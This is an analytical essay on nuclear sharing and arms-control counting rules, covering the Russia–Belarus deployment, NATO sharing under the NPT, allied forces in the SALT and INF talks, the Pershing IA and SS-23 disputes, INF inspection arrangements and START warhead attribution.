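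In November 2024 Russia revised its nuclear doctrine and for the first time explicitly put Belarus under its nuclear umbrella, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations*. A treaty on security guarantees, signed in Minsk on 6 December, formalised this. At the same meeting Lukashenko publicly asked Putin for the Oreshnik, a new Russian missile. iSANS's *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2* (2025), a study of Belarusian official statements, treats the request as staged. Putin had already said in July that Russia would take "mirror measures" if the United States put long-range missiles in Germany, and Belarus was the only ally that could host them.

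According to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025), the Oreshnik can carry up to six nuclear warheads or containers of metal darts. With several warheads it probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres, so the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, would have banned it. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield near Krichev, five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely deployment site. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of the Russian brigade equipped with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new*).

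Belarusian Foreign Minister Maksim Ryzhenkov called the Oreshnik deployment a forced response to the militarisation of EU countries, according to Lenta.ru's *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026). A week later, on 25 November 2026, Belarusian state media published part of Lukashenko's interview with the French magazine *Le Point*. The journalist asked about a deal in which Russia would remove its nuclear-capable missiles from Belarus and the West would agree not to move missiles or nuclear weapons closer to Russia. Lukashenko said he did not dismiss such options, according to SB News' *Lukashenko on possible compromises during talks*.

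### Who owns, guards and fires

The warheads for the Iskanders and Su-25s are Russian, but the missile launchers and aircraft belong to Belarus, a split like the one in NATO's arrangement. Taranov and Sivitsky, in *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill*, put the Belarusian force at 8 to 12 Iskander launchers and about 36 nuclear-capable aircraft. This force would count toward Russia's total under a treaty that counted warheads, and toward Belarus's under one that counted launchers and aircraft.

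The Russian defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate handles the country's nuclear warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Video Indicates that Lida Air Base Might Get Russian “Nuclear Sharing” Mission*, Bill Moon, who has decades of experience working with the directorate, estimated that a storage site in Belarus would need about 100 of its personnel, including guards and maintenance staff. In Russian practice, missiles and warheads travel separately to a field storage point, where the directorate's troops attach the warheads to the missiles. A Belarusian crew would probably receive custody only after the armed missile was on its launcher and at the highest level of readiness. This resembles NATO's procedure, in which an allied pilot takes charge of an American bomb at take-off.

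Belarusian officials have given conflicting accounts of who could order a launch. Lukashenko has repeatedly said that the two presidents would decide together, which would give each a veto. But the head of his Security Council staff, Aliaksandr Valfovich, said in December 2024 that each president had his own "red button" and that only the Belarusian president could use the nuclear weapons in Belarus. iSANS concludes that the Kremlin controls the weapons and that Minsk could at most refuse to take part. Its earlier report, *The Belarusian Nuclear Myth*, calls Lukashenko's role in the decision chain symbolic.

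The arrangement Valfovich described would violate the NPT even on the narrow Western definition of control from the 1960s, because Belarus could fire the weapons without Russia's agreement. He probably wasn't describing a real procedure, because no outside evidence supports him and Russia would be giving up control of its warheads to a much weaker ally.

Russia and Belarus divide the roles differently for the Oreshnik. Putin said the missiles would belong to Russia's Strategic Missile Forces but Minsk would choose the targets, and Lukashenko asked for Russian specialists to service and launch them. Belarus would then have some control over a weapon it neither owned nor held. iSANS suspects that Putin said this to create uncertainty and spread the blame for a strike. Lukashenko has claimed that the whole launch system except the missile is Belarusian, because Belarusian factories build the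 vehicle. But building the vehicle does not prove that Belarus owns it, and the finished vehicles go to Russia to be fitted with missiles.

He has also said that an Oreshnik strike from Belarus would not be nuclear. If the missiles carry only conventional warheads, Articles I and II do not apply to them, no matter who picks the targets.

### Are the warheads in Belarus?

The claim that Russian warheads have arrived in Belarus relies on statements by the Russian and Belarusian governments. Independent analysts have found construction that would suit nuclear weapons but have not found any warheads.

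In *Russian Nuclear Weapons Deployment Plans in Belarus*, an early survey of satellite images, Federation of American Scientists analysts were "underwhelmed" by the lack of visible preparation. Their follow-up, *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage*, reports new security fences and an access point at a depot near Asipovichy, in central Belarus. It also cites a leaked CIA report from February 2023, according to which a senior Russian officer had inspected a site in the area as a possible warhead store. *Russia Develops Infrastructure for Operational Use of Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (Taranov, 2025) describes extensive fortification of the depot and nearly complete facilities nearby for a missile brigade with 12 launchers.

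RFE/RL found a more specific clue in documents for a new railway line to the depot. They mention a store of chemicals for iodine treatment, which protects people after a nuclear accident. Belarusian law requires such stores only within 100 kilometres of a nuclear power station or the Chernobyl exclusion zone, and the depot is near neither. The planners may therefore have expected nuclear material at the site, but the documents do not show that any arrived.

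Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, found no evidence that Russia had delivered warheads to Belarus and argued that its system for handling them rules out such a move (Pozirk, *UN researcher doubts presence of Russian nukes in Belarus*). In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called its nuclear weapons in Belarus a counterweight to Kyiv and NATO (RT, *МИД*, 2026). Four days later a Ukrainian broadcaster quoted a senior NATO official as saying that the infrastructure existed but NATO saw no sign of warheads, and that their arrival would not change NATO's overall situation (24 Канал, *В НАТО ответили, есть ли российское ядерное оружие на территории Беларуси*).

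Military exercises have not settled the matter. Before the Zapad exercise of September 2025, Belarusian officials suggested it would include impressive nuclear drills. Lukashenko said afterwards that the forces had practised launching tactical nuclear weapons. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) noted that either the drills did not take place or the Russian and Belarusian media did not show them.

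In May 2026, Russia and Belarus held what Putin called their first joint training in managing strategic and tactical nuclear forces. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) reports his remark and describes mock deliveries of warheads to Belarusian missile units. Belarusian Su-25s also took part, but the institute's *Lida Shuffle* (2026) suggests that their drill was nuclear only in that the aircraft could carry nuclear weapons.

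On 21 May the chief of the Russian General Staff said that nuclear munitions had gone to Russian and Belarusian units, and he used the word "transfer". If the warheads were real and Belarusian crews took custody of them, Russia gave nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear state in peacetime, which even NATO's reading of the treaty forbids. It is more likely that the warheads were dummies and the wording was loose. *Nuclear force exercises in Russia and Belarus* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, concludes that the available information is not enough to determine whether any nuclear weapons went from Russia to Belarus.

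Russia and Belarus may be declaring weapons that are not there, whereas arms control inspectors usually look for weapons that a state has failed to declare. Both governments gain if others believe them, because Lukashenko gains status and Moscow can put pressure on NATO. The warheads could stay in Russia's Bryansk region, a few hours away by road, until a crisis. They would then count toward a territorial ceiling on Belarus only after they crossed the border, but toward a national ceiling on Russia throughout. A peace deal that removed the warheads would be hard to verify, because outsiders don't know how many, if any, are in Belarus.

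### Comparison with NATO's arrangement

| | United States and NATO hosts | Russia and Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Custody in peacetime | American soldiers guard the bombs, which have electronic locks | Russia's 12th Main Directorate handles the warheads, wherever they are |
| Delivery systems | Allied aircraft and pilots | Belarusian Iskanders and Su-25s, plus the Oreshnik in Russian service |
| Decision to fire | The US president must authorise use | Officially a joint decision, but analysts think Moscow decides |
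| Consultation | Nuclear Planning Group, with every member except France | Direct contact between presidents and general staffs, with no known equivalent of the group |
| Start | 1954, before the NPT | 2023, 55 years after the NPT opened for signature |

The Russian and NATO arrangements are most alike in custody and in the training of host-country crews. They differ more in consultation. NATO's members have a permanent committee for debating nuclear policy, while Lukashenko depends on his relationship with Putin. This makes Belarus a weaker partner, but it also makes the Russian arrangement easier to defend under the NPT, because it is harder to argue that a host has received control of the weapons when it has less say over them.

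The difference in timing is also less clear because Moscow had nuclear sharing arrangements during the Cold War too. Alberque (2025), in *China’s Underwhelming Effort to Undermine NATO’s Nuclear Deterrent*, writes that the Soviet Union began deploying nuclear weapons to East Germany in 1958 and later to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. Some of these deployments involved sharing similar to NATO's. Under the Vistula programme, for instance, the Polish army was to receive Soviet warheads in a war. Alberque therefore says that Russia "re-established" nuclear sharing in 2023.

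Russia cannot present the Belarus arrangement as the continuation of an old one. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, the Soviet warheads in Belarus went back to Russia, and Belarus joined the NPT in 1993 as a state without nuclear weapons. NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, by contrast, have run without a break since before the NPT.

Whether that continuity matters legally depends on why NATO's practice is lawful. Alberque says the United States has never claimed that the arrangements are exempt because of their age, and instead argues that the negotiators chose words that allow nuclear sharing. If he is right, a new arrangement with the same features is as lawful as the old one.

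### Russia's two positions

Russia and Belarus have not published a detailed legal defence. In 2023, Putin argued that the United States had long kept nuclear weapons in allied countries and trained allied crews to use them. "We agreed that we will do the same," he said, "without violating our obligations." When the two countries held joint nuclear exercises in 2024, they again said they were only mirroring NATO. The Jamestown Foundation pointed out that the Russian defence ministry had earlier justified the same exercises as a response to threats from Western officials.

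In 2015 and again in 2022, Russia accused NATO of breaking Articles I and II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by training allied crews and including allies in nuclear planning. Russia says it later trained Belarusian pilots and missile crews for nuclear missions. The chief of the Belarusian general staff said the 2025 exercises included planning for the use of tactical nuclear weapons. If Russia's accusation against NATO was correct, Russia and Belarus are also breaking the treaty. Putin's 2023 claim that the deployment in Belarus complied with the treaty therefore implies that NATO was not breaking it in 2015.

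Governments may revise their legal views, so Russia could say it has changed its mind. But it would then have to accept NATO's reading of the treaty and drop the accusation. It seems to have done so in practice. Alberque writes that Russia abandoned its campaign at NPT meetings after 2023. A joint statement by the two presidents in March 2025 still listed NATO's "joint nuclear missions" among the alliance's most destabilising actions, but the passage iSANS quotes does not call them illegal.

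Russia could instead keep the accusation and present the Belarus deployment as a response to NATO's breach. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets any party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's material breach radically changes every party's position, and disarmament treaties are the standard example. But Russia would have to show that nuclear sharing had this effect, which is hard because it stayed in the NPT for decades while the sharing continued. Putin has not made this argument, and he said that Russia was keeping its obligations.

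Russia's best reply to its critics is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should treat it and the United States equally. Articles I and II do not mention NATO, so if they allow the United States to store bombs in Belgium and train Belgian pilots, they also allow Russia to do the same in Belarus. The other parties had more than 50 years to amend the treaty or agree on a stricter reading, and they did neither.

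NATO governments cannot easily answer this on legal grounds. In July 2024 two Chinese institutes published a report arguing that peacetime training of allied pilots was a "special form" of proliferation. Alberque, defending NATO, replies that by this reasoning Russia's training of Belarusian crews also breaks the NPT. He rejects the reasoning and says that no such training or exercise so far has contributed to proliferation. His defence of NATO therefore also applies to Russia, at least for peacetime training.

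NATO's stronger answer is to object to what Russia is doing with the weapons. Russia announced the deployment during its invasion of Ukraine, which it had launched partly from Belarus, and has used nuclear threats to discourage Western help for Kyiv. A government can consistently hold that a deployment is both legal and dangerous. NATO states could also make one legal objection without condemning their own arrangements. If Belarus really had its own "red button", it would have a power that no NATO host has.

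It would be harder to argue that only existing arrangements are lawful, because Articles I and II of the NPT don't distinguish old arrangements from new ones. The concern about new arrangements in the 2026 Review Conference's first draft may still be sensible policy, since each one gives more states a part in nuclear operations.

Neither alliance has a good justification for handing nuclear weapons to an ally in wartime. If the treaty still applies in war, as Hood finds, Russia may not give a warhead to a Belarusian crew any more than the United States may give a bomb to a Belgian pilot. Russia's position is arguably weaker, because on Selezneva's account the Soviet Union refused in 1967 to be bound by the American view that the treaty lapses after a decision to go to war. If Russia adopted that view now, it could claim that the treaty had already lapsed because it has been at war with Ukraine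 since 2022, although American officials had a general war in mind.

### An exception that others could use

The NPT allows NATO's nuclear arrangements because it does not address stationing, training or planning. The negotiators left that gap with NATO in mind, but any nuclear state can use it. Russia did so in 2023 without needing anyone's consent, and China could do the same with one of its allies.

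A treaty can instead limit an exception to existing arrangements, as New START did in its transfer ban. Such a clause would have let NATO keep its nuclear sharing, but Russia could not have cited it to justify a new arrangement with Belarus. The drawback is that the other side has to accept its rival's privilege in writing, which the Soviet Union was unwilling to do for NATO in 1966.

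## US weapons in Europe and allied forces in the SALT and INF negotiations

The NPT doesn't cap the size of nuclear arsenals, so its negotiators could leave American weapons in Europe out of the text. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 to negotiate such caps. They had to decide whether an American bomber in Europe that could reach Soviet territory was a strategic weapon, and whether a British missile submarine counted toward either side's limit. They argued about both questions for most of the next two decades.

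### Two definitions of "strategic"

Soviet negotiators wanted the talks to cover any American or Soviet weapon that could reach the other side's territory, according to a history of SALT published by Russian Life (2007). This definition included the *forward-based systems*, the US nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles deployed near the Soviet Union. At the time, these were mostly short- and medium-range bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. The Americans wanted to cover only intercontinental weapons and missiles on submarines.

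The disagreement came from geography, because the Soviet Union's allies were its near neighbours while the United States had allies across two oceans. An American bomber in England could attack the Soviet Union, but a Soviet bomber of the same range in East Germany could attack only Western Europe. Moscow's definition would therefore have added many weapons to the American total and hardly any to its own. It would also have left out the Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, which the American aircraft were partly there to offset. But the Soviet argument also had merit, since an American bomb would do the same damage in Kiev whether it was launched from England or the United States.

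The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons classified land-based missiles by range. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), a missile was intercontinental if its range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the US mainland and the north-western edge of the Soviet mainland, about 5,500 kilometres. This classification did not depend on where a missile was aimed. A US intelligence estimate of October 1972, available from The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 1,527. The total included 120 launchers that the analysts thought might be meant for targets in Europe, because their missiles could reach the United States.

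The table below applies different counting rules to the missile launchers of 1972. The American figures are the 1,054 land-based missiles and 656 submarine missiles that the US chief delegate listed early in the talks, according to TIME's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*. The Soviet figures come from the intelligence estimate, which put submarine launchers at 516. The table omits heavy bombers because the Interim Agreement did not limit them.

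| Rule | Western total | Soviet total |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental and submarine missiles, counted toward the owner | 1,710 | 2,043 |
| The same, plus British and French submarine missiles in service or under construction | 1,854 | 2,043 |
| The same, plus every US aircraft that can carry a nuclear bomb to Soviet territory | 1,854 plus the aircraft | 2,043 |
| Only missiles intended for the other superpower | 1,710 | 1,923, if the 120 were meant for Europe |

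The two governments never agreed on how many aircraft belonged in the third row. A fighter-bomber can carry conventional or nuclear bombs, and its range depends on its load, its flight path and whether it refuels in the air. A carrier's aircraft may be within range of the Soviet Union one month and out of range the next. Missiles in silos raise none of these problems and can be counted using satellite images.

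American officials sought to reject the Soviet proposal rather than look for a compromise figure. At one planning meeting, the record of which the CIA has released, they assigned a working group to draft several ways of doing so. Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, called the weapons "non-limited nuclear systems" at that meeting and explained that officials had been calling them forward-based systems.

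### SALT I and the Soviet claim to compensation

The Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years and did not mention aircraft in Europe. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. The United States would have had to retire 54 older land-based missiles to go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

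Nine days before the signing, the head of the Soviet delegation, Vladimir Semenov, said in a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union agreed that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. That matched Britain's four submarines and the five France had or planned, each with 16 missiles. Semenov said that if the allies went above the number they had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would have the right to build correspondingly more.

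Semenov also complained about American submarine bases abroad, such as Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain. A submarine sailing from Scotland reaches its patrol area sooner than one sailing from South Carolina, so a fleet with foreign bases can keep more of its missiles within range. He said the agreement's limits "only partially" made up for this advantage, and he wanted the bases closed through later talks.

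The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, answered on 24 May that the United States did not accept these considerations as valid. Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. A unilateral statement that the other party rejects does not change an agreement, but the Soviet Union had announced in advance how it would justify exceeding its limit. Britain and France did not go beyond nine submarines before the agreement expired in 1977, so the Soviet Union never had occasion to use this justification.

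The Soviet limit was 240 launchers higher than the American one and 150 higher than Semenov's combined Western figure. The two governments signed these limits without agreeing on their purpose, so whether any of the difference was compensation depends on whose explanation one accepts. The agreement's text describes the limits as the launchers each side already had or was building, plus replacements for old ones. In March 1974, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Kissinger that seven of the submarines were compensation for geography, and Kissinger asked, "What seven?"

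### The Vladivostok accord and SALT II

At the same meeting in Moscow, which the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for March 1974 records almost word for word, Brezhnev produced a map of the area that American weapons around the Soviet Union could reach. It included Tashkent, Baku and more than half of the European part of the country. He asked whom such weapons could be aimed at, if not at the Soviet Union. Kissinger replied that the map combined submarines and aircraft, and that only the aircraft were in dispute because the agreement already counted the submarines, whatever port they used. Brezhnev also proposed that both navies remove all ships and submarines carrying nuclear weapons from the Mediterranean. This would have limited where the weapons could be without changing either side's total.

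By the autumn Brezhnev had proposed that each side have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers by 1985, but that the United States have only 2,200 until then because of its allies' submarine missiles. A briefing paper for President Gerald Ford, attached to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, advised that a limit of 2,200 would have virtually no effect on American weapons programmes in the near term. The main objections were that the limits would look unequal for several years and that the United States would be "acknowledging the principle of counting Allied forces". The difference of 200 was larger than the 144 allied launchers of 1972, so it seems to have been a bargaining figure rather than a count of them.

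Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first day shows that the two sides had already agreed to leave forward-based systems aside, although Brezhnev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, kept returning to them. When Ford said that Congress would not accept unequal limits, Gromyko answered that Soviet citizens would have their own questions about American bases in Europe, the US fleet in the Mediterranean, the submarines in Western European ports, and British and French nuclear weapons.

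Kissinger admitted that he would have preferred unequal limits, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more missiles with multiple warheads for the United States. He said the last 200 American launchers would not be very good. But an equal total was much easier to defend in Washington. In response to some of Gromyko's points, Ford then offered, "most reluctantly", to give up the submarine base at Rota in 1984.

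Brezhnev accepted limits that were equal from the start, with 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Neither American aircraft in Europe nor British and French missiles counted toward the total. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the following day, when the two countries signed the full treaty the president would state in a separate letter that the United States did not intend to use the Rota base after 1983 for submarines with nuclear weapons. Ford thus conceded little to exclude forward-based systems, and he made the concession outside the treaty and without Spain taking part in the talks. In the end Spain closed the base to these submarines, securing their departure by 1979 in a 1976 treaty with the United States.

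The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty, reproduced in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), kept the Vladivostok approach of equal limits on intercontinental weapons and submarine missiles. In the accompanying exchange of data, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union 2,504. These figures excluded American fighter-bombers in Europe or on carriers and Soviet missiles that could reach only Europe or Asia. Allied governments were more worried about the non-circumvention clause, which might have restricted American help to them.

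During SALT II, the two governments reversed positions over the Soviet Backfire, a medium-range bomber. American officials argued that it should count because it could reach the United States under some conditions, which applied the Soviet definition of "strategic" to a Soviet aircraft. Soviet officials replied that the Backfire was not an intercontinental weapon. Brezhnev gave a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range or increase its annual production, and the bomber was left out of the total.

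Moscow went back to its own definition in the 1980s, when it offered to cut nuclear weapons by half. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* objected that the definition would constrain all American nuclear systems but only the long-range Soviet ones. "All" is an exaggeration, since a short-range American weapon in Nevada would not have counted. Otherwise, American negotiators had made the same objection since 1969.

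### British and French missiles in the INF talks

SALT had left out the medium-range weapons on both sides, and by the late 1970s these included a new Soviet missile, the SS-20. It had three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet territory, but not the continental United States. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in five European countries starting in 1983, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in November 1981.

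The United States proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have any such missiles. The Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counting toward the Western 300, according to Santa Clara University's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*. Moscow counted 162 British and French missiles, made up of the same 144 submarine missiles as in 1972 and 18 on land in France. These would have left room under the ceiling for 138 other Western weapons, including British and French bombers. In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162. The United States would then have had none there, because its allies' missiles would have filled the Western quota.

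The Soviet argument started from the fact that British and French missiles could hit Moscow. The Soviet Union would hardly have treated them as neutral in a war. Brezhnev had told Ford at Vladivostok that people said France was outside NATO, but French missiles could reach the Soviet Union and not the United States. France had in fact left NATO's military command in 1966 but remained a member of the alliance. Britain and France were also planning submarine missiles with more warheads, so an agreement that ignored these forces would have let the Western total grow.

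The United States replied that it did not own the British and French missiles and could not order them to fire or promise to destroy them, and that neither Britain nor France had agreed to negotiate. Britain and France kept the missiles for their own survival, so West Germany could not assume that either would use them on its behalf. A right to match all three Western nuclear powers combined would also have allowed the Soviet Union more medium-range missiles than the United States.

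Each side's argument had a weakness. Britain had assigned its submarines to NATO and bought their missiles from the United States, so its force was less separate than France's, even though the British prime minister had the final decision on its use. The Soviet Union had already cited the same submarines in 1972 to justify a higher limit in SALT, so counting them in the INF talks would have compensated it for them twice. Moscow could answer that SALT II's equal limits gave it no compensation, but it had accepted them in 1974.

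In practice the two sides were arguing about the 572 American missiles, because counting the allied missiles would have left little or no room for new American ones. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first of the American missiles were arriving. During 1984 the deployments went ahead in West Germany, Italy and Britain while Belgium prepared for its own, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Talks did not resume until 1985.

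In 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces, and the treaty that he and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987 did not mention them. Each British missile counted under a ceiling of 300 would have reduced the number allowed to the United States by one. Once the proposed ceiling became zero, counting British and French missiles would have required their destruction, and neither government would have agreed to that. The Soviet Union also gave up little military advantage by dropping the demand, since its intercontinental missiles could still reach both countries.

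### West Germany's Pershing IA missiles

The same question arose over about 70 Pershing IA missiles, which West Germany owned but which carried American-owned warheads. Their range fell within the INF Treaty's limits. Moscow demanded their removal, and the United States answered that it did not own the missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

The Soviet argument was stronger for West Germany's Pershing IA missiles than for British submarines. A British prime minister could fire a Polaris missile without American approval, but West Germany could not arm a Pershing IA with a nuclear warhead until the United States released one. If a treaty had counted weapons toward the total of whichever country could veto their use, the Pershing IAs would have counted as American and the British Polaris missiles would not have.

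The United States based its answer on what the treaty counted. The INF Treaty eliminated missiles and launchers but not the warheads of American and Soviet missiles, because each party could remove the nuclear device from its own missiles before destroying them. Including the warheads for the German Pershings would have gone further than the rule for the two parties themselves. The United States also declared and destroyed the Pershing IA missiles it owned and kept in storage, so whether the treaty covered identical missiles depended on which country owned them.

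The Pershing IA was a German missile with an American warhead. In the NPT negotiations, Washington had treated only bombs and warheads as nuclear weapons, while the INF talks focused on missiles. Each definition is reasonable for its own treaty, but together they meant that nobody had to count the Pershing IA as a nuclear weapon.

West Germany ended the dispute in August 1987, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl announced that it would dismantle the missiles once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed theirs. The United States kept its principle that a bilateral treaty does not cover an ally's weapons, and the Soviet Union got the missiles removed. Because the pledge was unilateral and outside the treaty, it gave Soviet inspectors no right to check that West Germany had kept it.

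### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

While the Soviet Union was objecting to the Pershings, three of its allies had missiles of a type that the treaty banned, and the Soviets had not told the United States about them. The missile was the SS-23, which was mobile and could carry nuclear, chemical or conventional warheads. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them, 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, about two years before it signed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

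When it signed the treaty, Moscow declared 239 SS-23s. The US inspection agency monitored their destruction and confirmed that all 239 were gone, the Los Angeles Times reported on 23 March 1990. Including the transferred missiles, the known total was 311, so nearly a quarter were outside the count. *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), by US Representative Henry Hyde, a Republican, describes how the rest came to light. In October 1989 the Soviet Union announced that it had met its obligation to destroy the missiles. In March 1990 East Germany said that it was destroying some combat-ready SS-23s, and Washington learned only by asking that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had received them too.

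These missiles did not count under the rule the United States had defended for the Pershings. The treaty required each party to eliminate its own missiles, and if ownership had really passed in 1985, the figure of 239 was correct. American officials therefore complained mostly about the secrecy. One told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets would look "conniving", particularly after the fuss they had made over the West German missiles. Others thought the Soviets had simply lost track of the missiles. Hyde saw the episode as a warning about verification in general.

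The comparison with the Pershings depends on who controlled any nuclear warheads for the SS-23s. If the allies could use the missiles only with conventional warheads, the Soviet Union had made an ordinary arms transfer. If it was holding nuclear warheads for them, it had the same kind of arrangement with its allies that it was asking the United States to end. Either way, the negotiations dealt with the West German Pershings because everybody knew about them, while the United States had no chance to ask East Germany for a similar pledge. An owner-based rule needs a declaration of recent transfers as well as a list of present holdings. Otherwise, a state can shorten its list by giving weapons away before the negotiations end.

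The transferred missiles also outlasted the Soviet Union. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs in the 1990s, but Bulgaria and Slovakia apparently rejected an American request to do the same in July 1997. Slovakia dismantled its last ones in October 2000 after much American prodding, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, and Bulgaria, the last holder, did not agree to give up its missiles until May 2002. The treaty had required the two superpowers to destroy their own missiles within three years, but the United States had to persuade each new owner of the transferred missiles separately.

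### Inspections in the host countries

Counting missiles toward their owner settled whose total they belonged to, but inspectors still needed the host countries' consent to enter bases in Belgium or East Germany. The United States obtained that consent from its five Western European hosts in the Basing Country Agreement, and the Soviet Union made its own agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

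The full American text is in the Department of Defense's *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*. The five hosts agreed that Soviet inspections "may take place" on their territory and promised to help the United States carry out its obligations there, but they took on no other duties under the treaty. The United States remained "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its bases in their countries. If a host had blocked an inspection, the Soviet Union would have complained to the United States, which would have had to settle the matter with the host.

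An inspection followed a strict timetable:

- The United States passed on the Soviet notice at once, with the names of the inspectors and crew and the aircraft's flight plan.
- The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight after it learned that the Soviets had filed the plan. The aircraft had to land at one agreed airport in each country, such as Frankfurt or RAF Greenham Common.
- The United States told the host which site the inspectors would visit at least one hour before they left the airport.
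- The inspectors had to reach the site within nine hours of naming it. The host could choose the route but could not delay them beyond that.

The hosts accepted short notice of inspections, because longer notice would have given someone time to move a missile, but they kept some powers in return. A host could reject a proposed inspector within 15 days, but only for a criminal offence or an earlier expulsion. It could join the Americans in examining the inspectors' equipment and impound anything unconnected with the inspection. It could also nominate some of the escorts, ask for a briefing afterwards and have an inspector removed for breaking the rules. The inspectors received much the same immunity as diplomats. The United States paid for the meals, lodging and services that it asked the host to provide.

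The agreement also protected the host countries from later deals between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States could not propose or accept a change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they expressly agreed. If a host asked, the United States also had to use its own rights under the treaty to protect the host's rights.

Each of the five hosts had to approve the agreement under its own constitution. The White House sent it to the US Senate for information only, alongside the treaty, which needed the Senate's consent. The agreement was to enter into force with the treaty and last 13 years, which covered the three years of elimination and ten more years of inspections.

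In Soviet-allied countries, American inspection rights depended on who owned the missiles. The Soviet Union kept its own SS-12 missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In February 1988 its defence minister announced that it would begin dismantling and withdrawing them ahead of schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Dismantle SS-12 Missiles Before Treaty Vote*. American inspectors had a right to visit those sites because the missiles were Soviet, but not to visit an East German army base with East German SS-23s. Bulgaria had 24 SS-23s but hosted no declared Soviet missiles, so it was not a basing country and had no inspection agreement.

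## Basing bans and transfer clauses in the START treaties

The INF Treaty abolished a class of missile, so it did not need rules for how many warheads to count for each remaining missile. The two Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties, START I (1991) and New START (2010), let each side keep large numbers of intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, so they needed counting rules. They also had to stop either side from moving surplus weapons to an ally's territory or giving them to an ally's forces.

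### Declared launchers and attributed warheads

Both treaties counted weapons toward their owner. Under START I, each party listed its own missiles, launchers and bombers in a joint memorandum. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary, puts the September 1990 totals at 2,246 missiles and bombers with 10,563 warheads for the United States, and 2,500 with 10,271 for the Soviet Union. Each had seven years to cut these to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The American totals omitted aircraft in Europe and on carriers because the United States again refused to treat them as strategic.

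Under START I, each side calculated these warhead totals from the other's launchers, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Each side assumed that every launcher held a missile and multiplied the number of launchers by a fixed number of warheads for that type of missile. Under this *attribution* rule, the SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, counted as ten warheads, however many an individual missile carried.

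Attributing a fixed number of warheads to each missile works only if that number is realistic. START I barred both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more re-entry vehicles than its attributed number. A new missile type counted as the highest number of re-entry vehicles it had carried in a flight test, but a state could have kept that number low by testing with few re-entry vehicles. The treaty therefore set a minimum, equal to 40 percent of the weight the missile could carry divided by the weight of its lightest re-entry vehicle, rounded down. A missile that could carry 1,100 kilograms, with re-entry vehicles of 100 kilograms each, counted as at least four warheads even if every test had used two.

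The two governments bargained over some of the attributed numbers. They had agreed in 1987 that the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile would count as seven warheads. In 1990 Moscow announced that it had cut the load to three and destroyed the platforms that held seven, and the treaty used the lower figure. Bombers counted for much less than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight although it could carry up to 16. A bomber with only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

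New START replaced attribution with a count of the actual warheads on each missile, but it counted every nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead. To check the missile counts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), ten times a year each side could visit one of the other's bases and receive a list of the warheads on each missile there. The inspectors then chose a missile at random and checked it against the list.
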